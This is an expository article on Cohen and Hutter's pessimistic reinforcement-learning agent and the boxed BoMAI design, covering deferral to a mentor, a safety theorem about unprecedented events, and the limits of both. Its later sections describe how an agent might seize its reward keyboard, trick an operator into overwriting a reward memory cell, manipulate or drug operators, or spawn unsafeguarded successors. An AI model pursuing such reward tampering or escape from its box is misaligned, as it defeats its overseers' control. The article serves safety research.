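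Cohen's post applies this to an agent that might seize its own reward channel. The agent has two hypotheses: its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. As long as satisfied operators press the right keys, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so nothing the agent observes changes the ratio of their weights. A maximizer of expected reward might take over the keyboard just to find out which hypothesis is right. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its plausible set values the takeover at no more than it would be worth if reward depended on satisfaction, which is little because the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as a motivation for pessimism and say it is not conclusive. It fails if the satisfaction hypothesis has too little weight to be in the plausible set.

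### The optimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter took their formula from an agent with the opposite attitude. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that judge every plan by the best world in a finite set $\mathcal M$:

$$\pi^\circ=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal M}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

In the example above, an optimist with all three models in its set would take the novel action. It would do so even if the ruinous model were by far the most probable, as long as a harmless model remained in the set.

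Optimism is a way to make an agent explore. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes the simplest version, for a finite list of deterministic worlds. The agent picks the world in which it could earn the most and follows the best policy for that world. When an observation contradicts that world, the agent discards every world that the history rules out and picks again from the rest.

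This agent provably acts optimally in the end. Its list of worlds gets shorter each time it has to pick again, so at some point it picks for the last time. From then on it earns exactly what it could earn in the world it picked. The true world was also on the list, so this is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true world. The number of mistakes is also bounded. For example, with 100 possible worlds and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is more than 0.01 below the best achievable value on at most about 4,600 steps.

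But one mistake may do permanent harm. If the ruinous model in the example is true, the optimist takes the novel action and discovers that the harmless models were wrong. It is optimal from then on, but only because nothing it does makes any difference.

In their later paper, Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism mainly against cruder ways of exploring. Suppose one option has a return between 0 and 0.3, and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that always tries the option it is least certain about will choose the first, even though the best possible return there is lower than the worst possible return of the second. An optimist would choose the second. If a third option has a return between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimist takes it because it might return 0.85, while a pessimist still prefers the second because it returns at least 0.7.

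Optimism and pessimism can both be consistent in the sense of decision theory. In models with multiple priors, the subject of an influential 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, a decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist accepts a bet if its expected payoff is positive under at least one distribution in the set, whereas a pessimist requires it to be positive under all of them. Sunehag and Hutter note that such models are usually used to make decisions more cautious, but they chose optimism because an agent that learns by acting has to take risks to gain experience.

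They also considered an agent that first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some possible world, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the earlier example with two doors, this agent rules out both and has no guidance. Cohen and Hutter's agent can let a mentor choose instead. The mentor also supplies experience that a pessimist would never seek itself.

### When the agent defers

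Like the boxed agent, the pessimistic agent keeps posterior weights for world-models and for mentor policies. At each step it draws one world-model $\hat\nu_t$ and one mentor policy $\hat\pi_t$ at random according to these weights. It then compares two values:

$$X_t=V_{\hat\nu_t}^{\hat\pi_t}(h_{<t}),\qquad Y_t=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

$X_t$ is what the mentor would achieve from now on if both samples were correct, and $Y_t$ is the worst-case value of the agent's own plan. The agent also draws a positive random number $Z_t$, the noise, and defers to the mentor if

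$$X_t>Y_t+Z_t\quad\text{or}\quad Y_t=0.$$

The noise is drawn from the same distribution at every step, independently of everything else. It must have some chance of falling below any given positive number and some chance of exceeding 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest a uniform distribution on $(0,2]$. With this distribution, if the sampled value is 0.8 and the worst-case value is 0.7, the agent defers when the noise is less than 0.1, which has a probability of 5%. Since no value is greater than 1, the probability of deferring cannot exceed 50% unless $Y_t=0$.

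The full query probability, $\theta_t$, averages over all the samples the agent might draw. In the example with β = 0.95, the worst-case value is 0.7. If the agent is sure its mentor would take the novel action, it has a 90% chance of drawing a harmless model, which gives the mentor a value of 0.9. That is 0.2 above the worst-case value, so the agent queries with probability 10%. If it draws the ruinous model, the mentor's value is 0 and the agent does not query. The overall query probability is about 9%.

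This method is inspired by Thompson sampling, in which an agent follows the best policy for the world it has drawn. In the example, a Thompson sampler would therefore take the novel action at least 90% of the time. The pessimistic agent instead uses its samples only to decide whether to call the mentor.

Disagreement among the world-models makes the pessimistic agent defer only where it lowers the worst-case value of the agent's plan below what the mentor might achieve. Unlike the boxed agent and Mentee, the pessimistic agent has no reason to ask which of two corridors the mentor would prefer if it is sure that they are equally good, because neither choice would gain the mentor anything. It also has almost no reason to ask about a novel action that it expects the mentor to avoid, however sharply its models disagree about the outcome.

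Setting β = 0.85 can be dangerous because it leaves the ruinous model outside the plausible set. The worst-case value of the novel action is then 0.9, and none of the three models assigns the mentor a higher value, so the agent almost certainly takes the novel action without asking. The models' predictions differ as sharply as before, but the designers have set β too low for the agent to consider the ruinous one.

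### When every plan might end in ruin

If $Y_t=0$, every plan leads to zero reward forever in at least one plausible world. The agent therefore rates all plans as equally bad and would have to choose among them arbitrarily. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition, and their agent always defers to the mentor when it holds. In the two-door example, if both possible worlds are in the plausible set, each door has a worst-case value of 0, so the mentor chooses.

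This works because the agent considers only deterministic policies. Choosing a door by coin toss has a value of 1/2 in both worlds, so an agent that could plan to do that would have a worst-case value of 1/2 and might go through a door on its own. Cohen and Hutter justify the restriction by saying that some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is true for a single world-model but, as the doors show, not for the worst case over several.

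The zero condition could also make the agent ask forever. To prevent this, the designers never give it a reward below some positive number $\varepsilon_r$ (for example, they might use rewards from 0.1 to 1), although its world-models still allow for a reward of 0. According to Cohen's post, if the designers broke this rule, only the results about performance would fail, and the guarantee that the agent avoids unprecedented events would still hold.

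### The plausible worlds come to agree

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance. The first is that the agent's own plan eventually does at least as well as the mentor's policy $\pi^m$:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\Big)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Second, the query probability $\theta_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. Both results require nonzero prior probability on the true world and on the mentor's true policy, and both hold for every β below 1. As with the earlier agents, the comparison starts from the current history and ignores past losses.

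At first sight it is surprising that an agent that always plans for the worst can match its mentor. The explanation is that the worst plausible world becomes more and more like the real one. Cohen and Hutter call this lemma "Merging of Top Opinions". It uses the total variation distance between two world-models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events that concern the entire infinite future. According to the lemma, the largest distance between the true world and any model in the plausible set goes to zero:

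$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta} d(\nu,\mu\mid h_{<t})=0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $d$ compares forecasts of what will happen if the agent behaves as it actually does, sometimes acting for itself and sometimes calling the mentor.

Hutter (2009) had already done much of the work in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, building on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If a countable list of models includes the true one, then with probability 1, each model's weight either goes to zero or its forecasts of the whole future converge to those of the true model. Cohen and Hutter call this "Merge or Leave".

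A false model's forecasts can merge with the true model's without the agent ever learning which model is true. Suppose the true world is a coin with a fixed bias, and a rival model assigns a bias that changes with each toss, sometimes above the true value and sometimes below it, but approaching it over time. Hutter shows that the two models can keep overtaking each other in the ranking forever. This does no harm, because by then their forecasts are practically identical.

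Merge or Leave does not by itself guarantee that all plausible models eventually become accurate together, since the agent may have infinitely many models and its plausible set can change with every observation. Merge or Leave alone would allow the posterior weight to keep moving down the list of models forever, with each model entering the plausible set for a while before its weight fades. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of all the posterior weights add up to 1. Some finite group of models therefore ends up permanently holding more than β of the weight. From some point on, every model that enters the plausible set comes from one fixed finite list, and each model on that list merges with the truth. Because the list is finite, all of its models are eventually as accurate as desired at the same time.

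The lemma does not specify when that time will come. In an example from Hutter, one model predicts that every digit in a sequence is 1, while another predicts 1 for the first $n$ steps and 0 from then on. If the second model is true, the first still predicts correctly for $n$ steps, even though its forecast of the infinite future is completely wrong, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

Relying on the most probable models can also make learning slower than averaging over all of them. Suppose all the models are deterministic, the $i$-th model has weight proportional to $1/i^2$, and the thousandth model is true. According to Hutter's analysis, a learner that always predicts with the most probable model can get the next observation wrong 999 times before it reaches the true model, while a weighted majority vote makes at most about 20 errors.

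### Why the mentor cannot stay ahead

The lemma guarantees accurate forecasts only for the agent's actual behavior. The agent's true value is at least $\varepsilon_r$, so once its plausible models agree about that value, some policy has a positive worst-case value and the zero condition no longer occurs. From then on, the agent's probability of acting for itself at each step is at least the probability that the noise exceeds 1, which is 1/2 for the uniform distribution. This gives it enough experience of its own plan for the plausible models to agree about the plan too. Its pessimism about the plan then disappears as the plan's worst-case value approaches its true value.

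The proof shows that pessimism about the mentor's policy cannot forever keep the agent from trying a profitable route the mentor knows, even if the agent has a plausible model in which the route leads to ruin. Suppose the mentor's true value exceeds that of the agent's plan by more than 0.07 at infinitely many steps. As with the boxed agent, the weight of the true world and the true mentor policy stays above some positive level, so at each of these steps the agent has at least some fixed chance of sampling both and drawing noise small enough to make it ask. The mentor therefore keeps taking over at such steps, and the plausible models' predictions converge on what happens when it acts for one step.

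Once the agent's plausible models agree about one step of mentor control, most of the mentor's advantage must come after that step. Otherwise, following the mentor for one step and then returning to the agent's plan would be substantially better in every plausible model, and would therefore have a higher worst-case value than the agent's plan. That is impossible, because the agent has already chosen the plan with the highest worst-case value. The mentor will therefore often still have an advantage after the first step, when the agent has a fixed chance of asking again. The plausible models then come to agree about two steps of mentor control, so most of the advantage must come after the second step. The same argument applies to three steps, four steps, and so on.

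Discounting limits how far in the future the mentor's advantage can lie. Rewards at least $k$ steps away contribute at most $\gamma^k$ to the value. In the proof, if the mentor's advantage is $7\varepsilon$, at least $3\varepsilon$ of it must come from beyond the first $k$ steps, however large $k$ is. For an advantage of 0.07, that is at least 0.03. But if the discount factor is 0.9, rewards at least 34 steps away contribute at most $0.9^{34}\approx 0.028$, so the mentor can't keep its advantage.

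This argument works for any pair of a world-model and a mentor policy that keeps a positive weight, even if it is not the true pair. In the long run, the true value of the agent's plan is at least what the mentor would achieve according to that pair. The query probability goes to zero for the same reason. When the agent samples a pair that keeps its weight, the mentor's value eventually exceeds the worst-case value by almost nothing, and the noise is almost always larger than that difference. Pairs that lose their weight are sampled less and less often.

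In a comment on Cohen's post, Rohin Shah says that the agent queries the mentor "finitely many times", but Cohen and Hutter prove a weaker result. They show that the query probability goes to zero, which still allows infinitely many queries. For example, if the probability at step $t$ were $1/t$, it would go to zero, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit. Only the queries due to the zero condition are certain to end.

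The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. If the true pair has a weight of 0.5 and the noise is uniform, the chance of sampling the pair and drawing noise below 0.01 is 0.0025, and the chance of this happening 34 times in a row is less than $10^{-88}$. The agent may learn much faster, since it can also ask for other reasons, but the proof does not guarantee this. Ebtekar and Cohen later criticized the design for its lack of convergence rates and its complicated rules for planning and asking, and noted that its guarantee covers only one mentor.

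### A mentor that flips a coin

In a simple world, Cohen and Hutter can prove that the agent does better than its mentor. There are two actions, heads and tails, with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its value is always 3/4. For every β, the agent's share of heads stays above one half in the long run:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \frac1t\,\#\{k\le t: a_k=\text{heads}\}>\frac12\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

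The proof uses only the guarantee that the agent eventually matches its mentor, which must hold at every late step, not just on average. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent alternates between heads and tails. Its average reward is 3/4, the same as the mentor's. Its value is about 0.763 just before it plays heads, but about 0.737 just before it plays tails, because the smaller reward then comes first and the larger one is discounted. Since 0.737 is below 3/4, the agent can't keep alternating. After a tails, it must soon play more heads than tails. The proof shows that, with this discount factor, this must happen within 48 steps, so the long-run share of heads is at least 51%.

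That is a small margin for an agent that could play heads every time, and the theorem does not show that the agent will do so. Pessimism may even give it a reason not to. A fair coin rarely comes up heads fifty times in a row, so the agent could have a plausible world-model in which such a run leads to ruin, and its history might contain nothing to contradict that model.

The example also shows that the agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1, answering a question Cohen and Hutter had raised. Suppose an observer sees only the actions and tries to tell whether they come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor always acts, the observer has only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain that the coin is biased. If the agent is in charge and the suspected bias is small enough, the observer is sure to become that certain eventually,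 whatever the value of β.

The argument that the agent would outperform a human mentor in complex worlds is informal. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and they expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit such patterns. They see this as the main reason to prefer it to an agent that only imitates people.

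The higher β is, the more certain a pattern has to be before the agent will rely on it. In a post, Cohen predicts that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before acting for itself. Cohen also doubts how useful the agent would be with β high enough for people to be confident of its safety, and says it might never become much better than a human. Shah takes this to mean that such an agent may always defer to its mentor. The theorem rules out permanent deferral for any fixed β below 1, but it sets no time limit, so the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would be willing to run it.

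## The guarantee about unprecedented events

The guarantee that the pessimistic agent eventually matches its mentor's reward does not protect against disaster, because it does not account for past losses. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove a separate safety theorem, called "Probably Respecting Precedent". For any event that has never happened before, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if β is high enough. This holds even if the designers do not tell the agent which events they fear. The mentor may still choose an action that causes the event.

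### What counts as an event

Formally, an event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history so far, together with the action just taken, belongs to the set. Examples are "Someone presses the red button" and, from Cohen's forum post, "Everyone is probably about to be dead." There must exist a program that can check for the event without taking too long, but nobody has to notice the event when it happens or be able to write down its definition.

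Cohen and Hutter state this condition using limits on computing time and memory. They give the agent every world-model that a program can run within these limits, and assume that the true world is one of them. The theorem covers an event if a program can check for it at every step within the same limits. For example, if the limits allow on the order of $t^3$ operations over $t$ steps, a check that needs $t^2$ operations at step $t$ is fast enough, because the checks through step $t$ need at most $t^3$ operations in total. If the agent has all world-models that run in polynomial time, the theorem covers all events that a program can check for in polynomial time.

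### A rival world that nothing can refute

The theorem bounds the probability of failure over the agent's whole, infinite lifetime:

$$P\big(\text{the agent itself makes }E\text{ happen for the first time}\big)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that is larger for simpler events.

The proof uses an alternative world, $\mu_E$, which behaves exactly like the true world until $E$ happens and gives only rewards of 0 from then on. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of the true world. A program for $\mu_E$ can be made by adding a check for $E$ and an instruction to set the rewards to 0 to a program for the true world. If the prior halves a world-model's weight for every extra bit and these additions take 20 bits, then $c_E=2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

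Until $E$ happens, the two worlds give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step, and their ratio never changes:

$$w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t}).$$

Ordinary experience cannot count against the rival. Even if the agent sees the red button go unpressed for a million days, it gets no evidence about what would happen if someone pressed it.

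The rival can still lose weight if the true world does. This can happen through bad luck, as when the lever in the earlier example fails several times in a row although it usually pays. But the average reciprocal of the true world's weight never increases, which limits how likely a large loss is. Imagine a share whose price is always this reciprocal, $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$. An investor buys it at the start and sells only if the price reaches $c$ times what it was. If the chance of that were greater than $1/c$, the investor would make money on average, even if the share were worthless in every other case. But nobody can expect to profit from a share whose price does not rise on average. This is the idea behind Doob's martingale inequality, which gives

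$$P\Big(\inf_t w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\le \frac{w(\mu)}{c}\Big)\le\frac1c.$$

For example, if the true world starts with a weight of 0.5, the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.005 is at most 1%.

The agent won't cause $E$ as long as the rival's weight exceeds $1-\beta$, because a model with that much weight is always in the plausible set. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ is worth 0 in the rival world, so its worst-case value is 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the zero condition holds and the agent defers to the mentor.

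The agent can therefore be the first to cause $E$ only if the rival's weight falls to $1-\beta$ or less, which means the true world's weight falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or less. Setting $c=c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ in Doob's inequality gives the theorem.

### How high β has to be

The true world's prior weight might be tiny, which would make the bound useless. Cohen and Hutter suggest a remedy: let the mentor choose all the actions during a training period, and use the posterior weights at the end of it as the new prior. Suppose this raises $w(\mu)$ to 0.5. For an event with $c_E=2^{-20}$ and an acceptable failure probability of 1%, the designers need

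$$1-\beta\ \le\ 0.01\times2^{-20}\times0.5\ \approx\ 4.8\times10^{-9}.$$

The agent has to consider world-models that together hold all but about five billionths of its posterior weight. Without training, if $w(\mu)$ were $2^{-100}$, then $1-\beta$ could be at most about $7.5\times10^{-39}$. Training can't improve $c_E$, because the ratio between the two worlds' weights stays fixed until $E$ happens.

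These values of β are far from the 0.99 that Cohen and Hutter used in their informal argument that the agent would outperform people. With β = 0.99, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of the event in this example is about 21,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The agent might still be very unlikely to cause the event, perhaps because it has no reason to or because another plausible world-model predicts a bad outcome. But at β = 0.99, the theorem gives a meaningful bound only if the rival's own prior weight is above 1%.

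The proof gives more than the theorem states, because a single β protects against many events at once. As long as the true world's weight stays above the same level, the agent will not be the first to cause any event with $c_E\ge2^{-20}$. In the example, the 1% is therefore the total probability that the agent is the first to cause any of these events, and the designers don't have to list them.

Cohen writes in the post that the designers only need an upper bound on the computational complexity of the bad outcome. That bound is enough to decide which world-models the agent needs, but to choose β, the designers also need to know how small $c_E$ might be. Cohen adds that less simple events require a higher β. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe human extinction in terms of an agent's history. If it took 100 bits instead of 20, $1-\beta$ would have to be below $4\times10^{-33}$.

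In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020), a reply to the proposal, Stuart Armstrong objected that there is no guidance on how to set β and that the best value may vary considerably with the circumstances. The theorem provides some guidance, since a higher β always strengthens the bound, and anyone who could estimate $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ could calculate a sufficient value. But nobody can estimate them for a real catastrophe, so Armstrong's objection still applies in practice.

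### Causing something now and causing it later

The theorem is about events that happen at the moment of acting, so their definition matters a great deal. Let $E$ be the event that someone acts while the building is visibly on fire. The first time the agent sees a fire, every action it could take belongs to $E$. All its plans then have a worst-case value of 0, so it hands over to the mentor. Handing over is sensible, but may come too late if the agent lit a slow fuse an hour earlier. In the rival world, an agent that lights the fuse loses only the rewards from the fire onwards. If the agent acts once a minute and its discount factor is 0.9, those rewards make up less than 0.2% of the value when it lights the fuse, so even a small immediate gain could outweigh them.

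Cohen's post answers this by applying the theorem to the event "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause a fire with probability at least $p$", which happens when the agent lights the fuse. The theorem covers this event if a program can check for it quickly enough. Cohen warns that this check may not be quick enough even if checking for the fire itself is easy. A program can detect a fire from the latest observation, but to decide whether an action will lead to one, it has to forecast many possible futures.

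Those futures also depend on what the agent does later, which is much harder to compute than any of its world-models because the agent chooses its actions by comparing them. One way to avoid this problem is to consider what would happen if the mentor took over right after the action. The theorem covers that version of the event if the mentor's behavior is easy enough to compute. The main obstacle is computing time. The event's description need not be much longer, since the rival's program already contains a program for the true world and can use it to make forecasts.

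### Two corollaries

Cohen and Hutter draw two conclusions from the theorem. The first, "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", applies it to the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives a probability of exactly zero, given the history so far. The mentor can't cause this event, so it never happens unless the agent causes it first. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent only ever takes actions the mentor might have taken. Again, a program must be able to check within the limits whether the mentor's probability is zero.

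For a human mentor, this may rule out very little. People mistype, slip and act on whims, so few actions have a probability of exactly zero. The corollary also covers only single actions. The mentor who flips a coin might choose heads at any step, so the corollary allows the agent to choose heads every time, although the mentor would almost certainly never do that. The theorem can cover patterns, because "fifty heads in a row" is an event, but a run of that length will eventually occur by chance if the mentor keeps flipping.

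An agent that maximizes reward may value money or control over a computer as a means to more reward. Cohen and Hutter call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if some policy that causes it has a positive value from that point on. The second corollary is that, with the same probability as in the theorem, no unprecedented event that the theorem covers is useful to the pessimistic agent in this sense, because the agent's plausible set contains the rival world, in which the event ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter describe the result as fairly trivial, since it follows at once from the proof. But it does mean that the agent has no incentive to look for a way to cause such an event, since by its own worst-case calculation it would have nothing to gain afterward.

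### How far the agent is as safe as its mentor

The theorem implies that the probability of $E$ ever happening is at most the probability that the mentor causes it first, plus $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$. Because of the second term, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent is as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and the second term is 1%, the bound allows a risk about ten thousand times the mentor's. Reducing the second term to one in a million would require a $1-\beta$ of about $4.8\times10^{-13}$ in the earlier example.

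The mentor's share of the risk also differs from the risk of letting the mentor do the whole job, because the mentor, while acting on fewer and fewer steps, has to deal with situations that the agent has created. A pilot who would never let a plane stall may be unable to save one that the agent has already slowed almost to stalling speed. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own agent, whose safety guarantee also depends on mentors who never cause the bad event. They say that researchers need to study how feasible this is when each mentor inherits the consequences of others' actions.

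If the mentor causes $E$, the protection ends. The rival world predicts a reward of 0 from then on, but the designers never give a reward that low, so the next reward rules that world out. After that, the agent may cause $E$ any number of times. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah gives the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it.

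A mentor might push the button once during a drill, while it is disconnected. If the agent's history shows whether the button is connected, the drill sets a precedent for pushing the button but not for pushing it while it is connected. Pushing it a second time is also a separate event. The theorem still applies to both events, but they take more bits to describe and therefore need a higher β. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a version for their agent that covers the $n$-th occurrence of an event directly. The pessimism their bound requires grows in proportion to $n\log^2(n+1)$, so preventing the thousandth occurrence takes about 100,000 times as much pessimism as preventing the first.

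A mentor's ordinary work can also set dangerous precedents. Ebtekar and Cohen worry that their agent could create a successor without the same safeguards, and that a mentor might not be able to stop the successor by taking control of the original. If the mentor has never started a program that acts on its own, the pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to start one. But a mentor who is a programmer may start such programs every day. Distinguishing the dangerous successor from those programs would then require a more detailed description, and the agent's β may not be high enough to cover it.

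### Harmless novelty

The proof doesn't depend on whether $E$ is bad. A world in which curing a disease ends all reward can have as much weight as one in which pressing the red button ends all reward. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the same limitation in their agent, which cannot achieve a simple outcome for the first time if doing so takes more ability than its mentors have.

In the earlier example, up to about a million different events could have a $c_E$ of at least $2^{-20}$, because the true world has half the prior weight and the other half is split among all its rivals. Except for the 1% chance of failure, the agent won't be the first to cause any of these events. It can still outperform its mentor by making better use of things that have happened before, or by doing something new that takes many bits to describe. The mentor can also be the first to cause an event, for example by giving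 a patient the first dose of a new drug.

Shah compares pessimism to impact measures, which penalize an agent for having large effects on the world. Both ignore what people value, and Shah is unsure whether such a method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. But Shah also thinks people underrate the point that, in a sense, avoiding an existential catastrophe only requires that AI systems don't do "crazy high-impact things in new situations".

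Shah also explains why uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent careful. In earlier work on inverse reward design, an agent encounters an unfamiliar lava tile and infers only that it should be uncertain about the tile's reward. The expected reward is still 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to avoid the lava, and avoiding it requires risk-averse planning.

Pessimism is only partly comparable to an impact measure. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that an agent that minimized change would probably kill everyone and then shut down, because living people keep changing the world. The pessimistic agent gets no reward for preventing change, and killing everyone would itself be unprecedented.

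Armstrong gives an example in which avoiding novelty could be dangerous. An AI unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Pressing it might start a launch or cancel one, so leaving it alone isn't always safe. The pessimistic agent can also ask its mentor. If pressing the button leads to ruin in one of its plausible world-models and not pressing it leads to ruin in another, all its plans have a worst-case value of 0 and the mentor decides. But the agent may consider only the danger of pressing the button, and would then leave it alone even if pressing it would cancel a launch. This would still satisfy the theorem, since the agent has avoided the unprecedented act of pressing the button.

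### Every moment is new

Some events happen no matter what the agent does, such as the arrival of step 1,000 or any other step. Ebtekar and Cohen express this formally. Because a step's number identifies it, something new about that step can be described with at most a fixed number of bits more than the number itself requires. For every step, there is therefore a rival world in which all reward ends at that step. If the agent still considers that world plausible when the step arrives, every plan has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent has to defer.

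The encoding of numbers in Ebtekar and Cohen's paper takes about $\log_2 t+2\log_2\log_2(t+1)$ bits to describe the number $t$. If the rest of the rival's program adds ten bits, the true world's weight stays at 0.5, and $1-\beta$ is $4.8\times10^{-9}$ as before, the agent has to defer on each of roughly the first thousand steps. After that, it may still have to defer at steps whose numbers have especially short descriptions, such as step one million.

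Deferring for a thousand steps may be acceptable. But on the same assumptions, the β needed to protect against an event that takes 100 bits to describe would make the agent defer for about the first $10^{25}$ steps. At one step per second, that is far longer than the age of the universe. The agent can tell a catastrophe from the arrival of a certain step only by the length of the description, so strong protection against the catastrophe also makes the agent very wary of the step.

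This is consistent with the theorem that the query probability eventually goes to zero, because the rivals' total weight is limited and only finitely many of them can have enough to make the agent defer. A prior that gave less weight to worlds that change at a fixed time would shorten the wait, but it would also make the agent slower to recognize real changes of this kind, such as a contract expiring on a certain date. The calculation supports Cohen's doubt that a highly pessimistic agent would be useful.

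### Would a pessimistic agent seize its reward channel?

Cohen suspects that much less pessimism would be enough to stop the agent from taking over its own reward channel. The informal argument about the keyboard works as long as the plausible set contains the satisfaction hypothesis, in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction rather than on which keys someone presses. Cohen and Hutter place the operators at a keyboard in Oxford and note that keeping permanent control of it could plausibly require controlling all existing infrastructure, because anyone left with power might take the keyboard back.

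Preventing a takeover of the keyboard might take less pessimism than the theorem requires. The rival world in the proof is the true world with an arbitrary extra rule, which adds bits to its description and so lowers its weight. The satisfaction hypothesis needs no such rule. It is a different explanation of the rewards the agent has already received, and it might have substantial weight. If its weight were 5%, β = 0.95 would be enough to include it.

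But it might also have much less. A program that reads a number off a keyboard may be far shorter than one that works out how satisfied a person is. The operators' mistakes can also count against the satisfaction hypothesis. If an operator accidentally enters 0.1 instead of 0.9 and then apologizes, the agent learns that the reward matched the number typed. This refutes any version of the hypothesis in which satisfaction determines the reward exactly.

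The operators' satisfaction is also a poor safeguard if the agent can produce it by deceiving or drugging them. The agent would then need another plausible world-model, in which such manipulation goes badly. One such model is enough, because adding models to the plausible set can never raise a plan's worst-case value. But nobody has shown that a realistic prior would give enough weight to a suitable model for every way of tampering with the reward.

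The theorem offers a more rigorous argument if the mentor has never tampered with the reward and a program can check quickly enough whether an action amounts to tampering, but it requires the much higher β calculated earlier. Cohen and Hutter say that, in the spirit of pessimism, people should take the worrying half of the informal argument more seriously and demand more rigor from the reassuring half. Cohen (2023) later argued more broadly, in an Oxford doctoral thesis, that pessimism is a viable path to safe artificial agents when they can measure their own uncertainty well.

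## The boxed agent with no use for outside power

The pessimistic agent needs a plausible world-model that predicts a bad outcome if it seizes its reward channel. The boxed agent, which hands whole episodes to its mentor, is instead meant to gain no reward from power over the outside world. Its full name is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It is "myopic" because it counts only the rewards of the current episode, and "boxed" because it runs in a sealed room.

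Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to reach. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception.

### A room with one door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints a text on a screen, and the operator types a text and a reward between 0 and 1. A different person, the mentor, writes the agent's texts during the episodes that the agent hands over. For simple tasks, a program can give the rewards instead of an operator. Cohen and colleagues say that the operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, need a human judge, and not as a safety measure.

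The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. To get out, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, and the door then locks again. Each episode also has a time limit.

Suppose the operator gives a reward only on the last step, and honest work would earn 0.7. The agent could instead try to persuade the operator to go out and start something that would eventually give the agent control of its own reward, but this would earn no more than honest work. If the operator leaves before the last step, the episode's reward is 0. If the operator enters 0.7 before leaving, the agent still gets 0.7, because later events cannot change a reward already given and the agent doesn't count the rewards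 of later episodes.

Cohen and colleagues make the same argument with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can influence what. During an episode, the agent's actions affect the room, and the room affects the rewards. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, so no chain of arrows leads from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

The argument is meant to hold even if the agent knows about the outside world. A sufficiently advanced agent would infer that this world exists, even though it never observes it directly. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an omniscient BoMAI would carry on with its task, because it would see that outside power would come too late to be useful.

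### A reward that someone could overwrite

The diagram describes the real world, but the agent plans with its own world-model, which may be wrong. Experience can correct some mistakes, such as a belief that rewards continue after the door opens, but ordinary experience cannot correct a mistake about what determines the agent's reward. The computer stores the reward the operator types in memory, where someone could later change it. The agent might therefore consider two hypotheses: its reward is the number the operator types, or it is whatever a certain memory cell contains when the next episode begins.

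If nobody has tampered with the cell, both hypotheses fit the agent's history equally well, so experience cannot change the ratio of their weights. The pessimistic agent's safety theorem relies on a rival world-model persisting in this way. Here the rival is dangerous because BoMAI plans with only its most probable world-model. If that model is the memory-cell one, the agent expects to earn 1 instead of 0.7 by tricking the operator, who then leaves the room and starts a process that overwrites the cell.

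Michael Cohen presented a draft of the design in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered prizes for good criticism. In the discussion, Cohen said it took months to notice the memory-cell problem. One commenter suggested a variant in which the agent might get the operator to run many copies of the same episode elsewhere, most of them ending in a high reward, and then expect to be in one of those. Cohen replied that this has the same form as the memory-cell problem, since the operator would have to leave the room to set up the copies.

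Cohen and colleagues draw the lesson that a causal diagram with "nice" properties does not by itself guarantee that the agent behaves nicely.

### Making memory expensive

The designers cannot delete the memory-cell hypothesis, because BoMAI's world-models are programs, and a program's code need not identify which part of the world its rewards represent. Cohen and colleagues instead designed a prior that favors world-models in which the outside world does not change during an episode.

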